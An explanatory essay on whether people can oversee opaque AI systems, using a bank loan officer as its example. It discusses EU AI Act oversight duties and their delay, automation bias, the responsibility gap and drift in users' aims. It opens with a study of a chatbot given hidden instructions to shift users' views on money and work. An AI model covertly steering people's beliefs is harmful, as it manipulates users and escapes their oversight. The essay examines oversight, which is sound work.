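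The control group in the basic income experiment also talked to a chatbot for twelve weeks, but theirs had no hidden instructions. If the ordinary model nudged everyone towards a particular way of thinking about money or work, both groups would have shifted together and the experiment would not have detected it. A bigger study with the same kind of control group would have the same problem.

It is hard to measure AI's influence by comparing users with non-users, because the two groups also differ in age, work and much else. Non-users also read articles that others wrote with AI, and talk to friends who have taken its advice. If a model's views spread this way, non-users' beliefs would change too, and the comparison would understate the model's influence. More than a billion people now use AI, so it is becoming harder to find anyone its influence has not reached.

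## What can fairly be asked of an operator who cannot understand the system?

It is fair to ask an operator who can't understand a system to find out where it fails, to give the people who check it enough time, evidence and authority, and to measure whether they catch its mistakes. An operator who can't do these things shouldn't use the system for decisions that matter. Making a loan officer review an opaque system's decisions and then blaming her for every mistake she misses is unfair.

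The usual safeguard is to keep a human in charge. At the bank, the officer can overrule any recommendation, but this helps only if she can tell when she should.

### What the person in charge needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and argue that oversight works only if the overseer meets four conditions. She needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what results from it. She needs epistemic access, enough knowledge to see a risk coming and know what would prevent it. She also needs self-control, including the ability to stay attentive, and fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to prevent the harm.

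Epistemic access doesn't have to be perfect, so opacity alone doesn't make oversight impossible.

Time is often the more immediate problem. Suppose she needs 20 minutes to judge a loan file properly, so she can judge 24 in an eight-hour day. If the bank sends her all 50 of the day's applications, she has less than 10 minutes for each.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. Suppose the bank sends her only the files the system is least sure about. If the system makes five mistakes that day and is confident about three of them, she can catch at most two, even if she judges every file she sees correctly.

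The operator also needs evidence that the system didn't write or select, or her verdict may just repeat the system's. She can't really refuse if her manager treats every override as a delay she has to justify.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turns much of this into legal duties. Some fall on the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, and others on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the bank would be a deployer.

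The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce its accuracy or create risks. Where appropriate, they must also include how well the system works for particular groups. None of this requires the provider to explain how the weights produce an answer.

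The European Commission's *Article 14* covers human oversight. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
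- interrupt the system safely.

The bank has duties too. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A deployer that has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. The separate duty to monitor the system is lighter for banks, which fulfil it by following existing financial rules on internal governance.

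These rules go further than the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) explains that the older rule concerns whether a human took part in the decision, while Article 14 concerns whether oversight is effective. An officer who approves every file without reading it takes part in the decisions without overseeing them. Data protection regulators have said that such rubber-stamping doesn't count as human involvement.

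But it is much harder to check that someone is able to override a system than to check that they were present. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that a regulator can verify this ability no better than a client can. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the law focuses on providers and neglects some causes of over-reliance, including the context in which people work. A provider can warn the officer about over-reliance, but the bank decides how many files she gets. The warning may also do little, as Naaman's team found with biased writing assistants.

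None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start for uses like the bank's on 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect six days earlier, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the change. The new dates are:

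| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as assessing creditworthiness | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU product safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already in use when the duties start will be subject to them only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design may therefore never have to comply with Article 14.

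The amendment also weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Green's objection

The law may require something people can't do. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised the official's discretion, and seven, including an early draft of the AI Act, required "meaningful" human input without defining it. Green found little evidence that people could do what any of these policies required.

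Part of his case rests on automation bias. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. But people who overrule a system often make things worse. American judges regularly reject advice to release defendants, which has led to more detention, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Requiring officials to override the system more often could therefore add errors.

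Green also argues that oversight rules let those who chose the system avoid blame. For example, Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline, although there would have been no false match if the department hadn't adopted the system.

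Courts have relied on human discretion in a similar way. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score as long as it didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

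One proposal would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify its use in writing and show by experiment that staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve it.

Green's evidence is mostly about risk scores and facial recognition, and some of it is positive. Staff at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight and that nobody knows by how much.

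### Designing the job so that it can work

Sterz and colleagues consider the same research mixed, and think it can show designers what helps. In one method, the system offers a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system decides. Otherwise a person picks from the set. On certain tasks, this made the combined decisions more accurate. However, designers need past cases with known answers to achieve that probability, and the bank has hardly any for the people it refused.

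*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar, says that effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. A misread bank statement can meet all three conditions. A wrong refusal usually fails the first because the file contains no sign of the error, so training the officer to look for it won't help.

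In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why even a well-designed job can deteriorate. Engineers automate a task partly because people do it unreliably, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. That person gets little practice at the task but needs more skill than usual in an emergency. Green cites Bainbridge's description of this as "an impossible task".

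Bainbridge also noticed that early supervisors of automated plants relied on skills they had learned by running the plants by hand, and that later supervisors wouldn't have those skills. The bank could have the same problem. An officer who judged files without the system for ten years may spot a strange recommendation that a colleague hired last year would accept. The bank might see no problem until the experienced officer retires.

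*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI systems that write and test software, suggests ways to detect this sort of decline. Applied to the bank, they would look like this:

| What the officer needs | What the bank could measure |
|---|---|
| Competence, kept up by regular practice without the system | How many planted errors she catches unaided |
| Time | How long she spends on a file, how long she has, and how many are waiting |
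| Information, including how uncertain the system is | How often decision records have gaps |
| Vigilance | Whether she catches fewer planted errors over time, and how her overrides compare with the system's error rate |
| Authority to stop the system | How long it takes to stop it in a drill |

Suppose the bank knows that the system misreads about 5% of statements, and the officer has corrected none of the last 400. She has probably let about 20 mistakes through.

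These measures cost money, since practice without the system gives up some of the time it was supposed to save. They also cover only the kinds of error someone thought to plant. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments use artificial checking tasks and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings. So Green seems right about the burden of proof, even if the designers are right that oversight can work. Before the bank counts its own officers as a safeguard, it should have to show that they catch errors.

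### The responsibility gap

Some harms would get past even a good reviewer. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could have foreseen and prevented it, but the operator of a learning machine may be unable to do either. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the responsibility gap. If the bank's system refuses the shopkeeper because of a combination of facts that no one had thought to test, perhaps nobody meets the conditions for blame.

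Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible, and that effective oversight is this responsibility plus fitting intentions. If the bank gives the officer no way to notice a wrong refusal, she lacks epistemic access. On this account, she can't oversee that decision effectively and isn't to blame for missing the error. The bank can't fairly call her a safeguard or blame her for such errors unless it gives her what she needs to notice them.

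One reply to Matthias is that whoever chose to use the opaque system is responsible for that choice. The bank's managers could foresee that the system would make some unfair refusals that nobody would spot, even though they couldn't foresee this particular one. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that we should think of the people who use such systems as similar to dog handlers, and that this makes it clear who is responsible. Someone who takes a dog into a crowd may be responsible if it bites a person, even if they couldn't have predicted that bite.

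This reply is strongest when the choice was careless. Suppose instead that the managers tested the system thoroughly and every alternative treated applicants worse. They may have done nothing wrong, but the shopkeeper has lost a loan she should have had. The bank could owe her a fresh decision or compensation even if no one is to blame. Similarly, manufacturers in many countries must pay for injuries from defective products even when they took reasonable care.

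Another reply is that organisations can answer for a decision when individuals can't. The developer knows about the training, the managers set the officer's workload, and the officer sees the applicant's file. Perhaps none of them has enough knowledge and control alone, but the bank can bring much of it together, reopen cases and stop using the system. But the bank might pay a fine without giving anyone who made the decision a reason to act differently next time. *Beyond accuracy* recommends recording in advance who justifies the assessment of a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. That record would make it harder to shift the blame to the officer afterwards.

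Neither reply gives the shopkeeper an explanation. Müller argues that the aim, for now, is for people to be able to explain the decisions they base on AI, not for the AI to explain its own reasoning. The bank could fairly require the officer to find grounds in the file that would justify a refusal without the system's recommendation, provided she looks for them before reading the recommendation.

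### Can trained judgement replace understanding?

Soldiers often have to rely on equipment they don't understand. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that soldiers can use such equipment responsibly if they have good character, trained judgement and some minimal knowledge of what the system does. Operators can get to know a system as a handler knows an animal, and learn to recognise when it is at the limit of its abilities.

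Under their rule, the default is still not to use an opaque system at all. They treat judgement as a limited resource that runs down with fatigue, stress and overload. In their example, a commander can handle the present threat herself but expects that a second front would overwhelm her. If one opens, and no simpler system or colleague can help, she might let an opaque system intercept incoming missiles within limits she has set. Someone who has delegated tasks should end the day with almost no judgement left. Otherwise, they delegated too early.

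The comparison with animal handlers works best where feedback is quick. A handler soon finds out whether the dog was right about a suitcase, and the commander sees whether the missile got through. The loan officer gets almost no feedback on her refusals, so ten years of them could make her more confident but no more accurate. A model update can also make her experience out of date.

In one of Wood and Rebera's own examples, a system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human reviewer looks at the video and sees that there is no weapon. The reviewer catches the error because the video allows an independent check, which requires no feel for the system.

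The rule also requires people to estimate how much judgement they have left when they are most tired. The programmers in METR's study couldn't tell whether AI had saved them time, which should have been easier to judge. A commander who has used up nearly all her judgement by evening also has little left if the system fails or the enemy does something unexpected. Wood and Rebera would have superiors take the decision away from people who judge themselves badly, but superiors would need some evidence of who those people are.

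Advocates of trained judgement accept that a user who doesn't know what mistakes a system might make, and how serious they could be, should not deploy it. They also accept that there is no sure way to stop a skill from fading if people always delegate the same task, and they present trained judgement as a supplement to technical and institutional safeguards. Trained judgement can therefore replace an ability to follow the computation, but not knowledge of how the system fails, which has to come from tests and records.

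### Who sets the aims?

A system can reliably pursue the wrong aim. Wood separates trust in a machine's performance from trust in its moral qualities, and gives the example of a targeting system that dependably finds and hits enemy vehicles but never checks whether civilians are nearby. An operator who judges the system by its hits may gradually care less about the danger to civilians.

There is some evidence that this happens. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated decisions about bail or sentencing. Seeing a risk score made them give more weight to risk relative to other considerations, and they didn't realise their priorities had changed.

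Suppose the officer cares equally about whether a loan will be repaid and whether the shop would be good for the town. Each gets a score, and she lends if the average is at least 60. The shopkeeper gets 40 for repayment and 90 for the town, an average of 65, so she lends. The system reports only the repayment score. After a year of reading those reports, she gives repayment 80% of the weight, and the same shopkeeper's weighted average is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 90 = 50. She now refuses the loan, though as far as she can tell, she is still applying her own standards.

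The same thing could happen to people with much more power, although these experiments didn't test it. A minister might ask a system which problems are urgent, what the options are and whether last year's policy worked. She could make every final decision herself, and sometimes overrule the system, yet choose only among aims that came from its advice. Being able to overrule it wouldn't protect her, because nothing would look like an error.

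This complicates the idea that opacity gives power to whoever runs the system. A bank that keeps its reasons secret has power over its applicants, but if it can't check the system's advice either, it may have less control over its own aims than it thinks. Müller suggests that democratic legitimacy may be a more urgent problem for governments when even the experts can't explain a system's output. A court can order a ministry to disclose reasons it has kept secret, but the ministry has none to disclose if nobody can explain the output.

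Before she consults the system, the minister could write down her aims and rank them. A year later, people who don't use the system could compare that list with her decisions. If her priorities have changed, that may be because she has learned something, but she should be able to defend the new ones with reasons and evidence that didn't come from the system.
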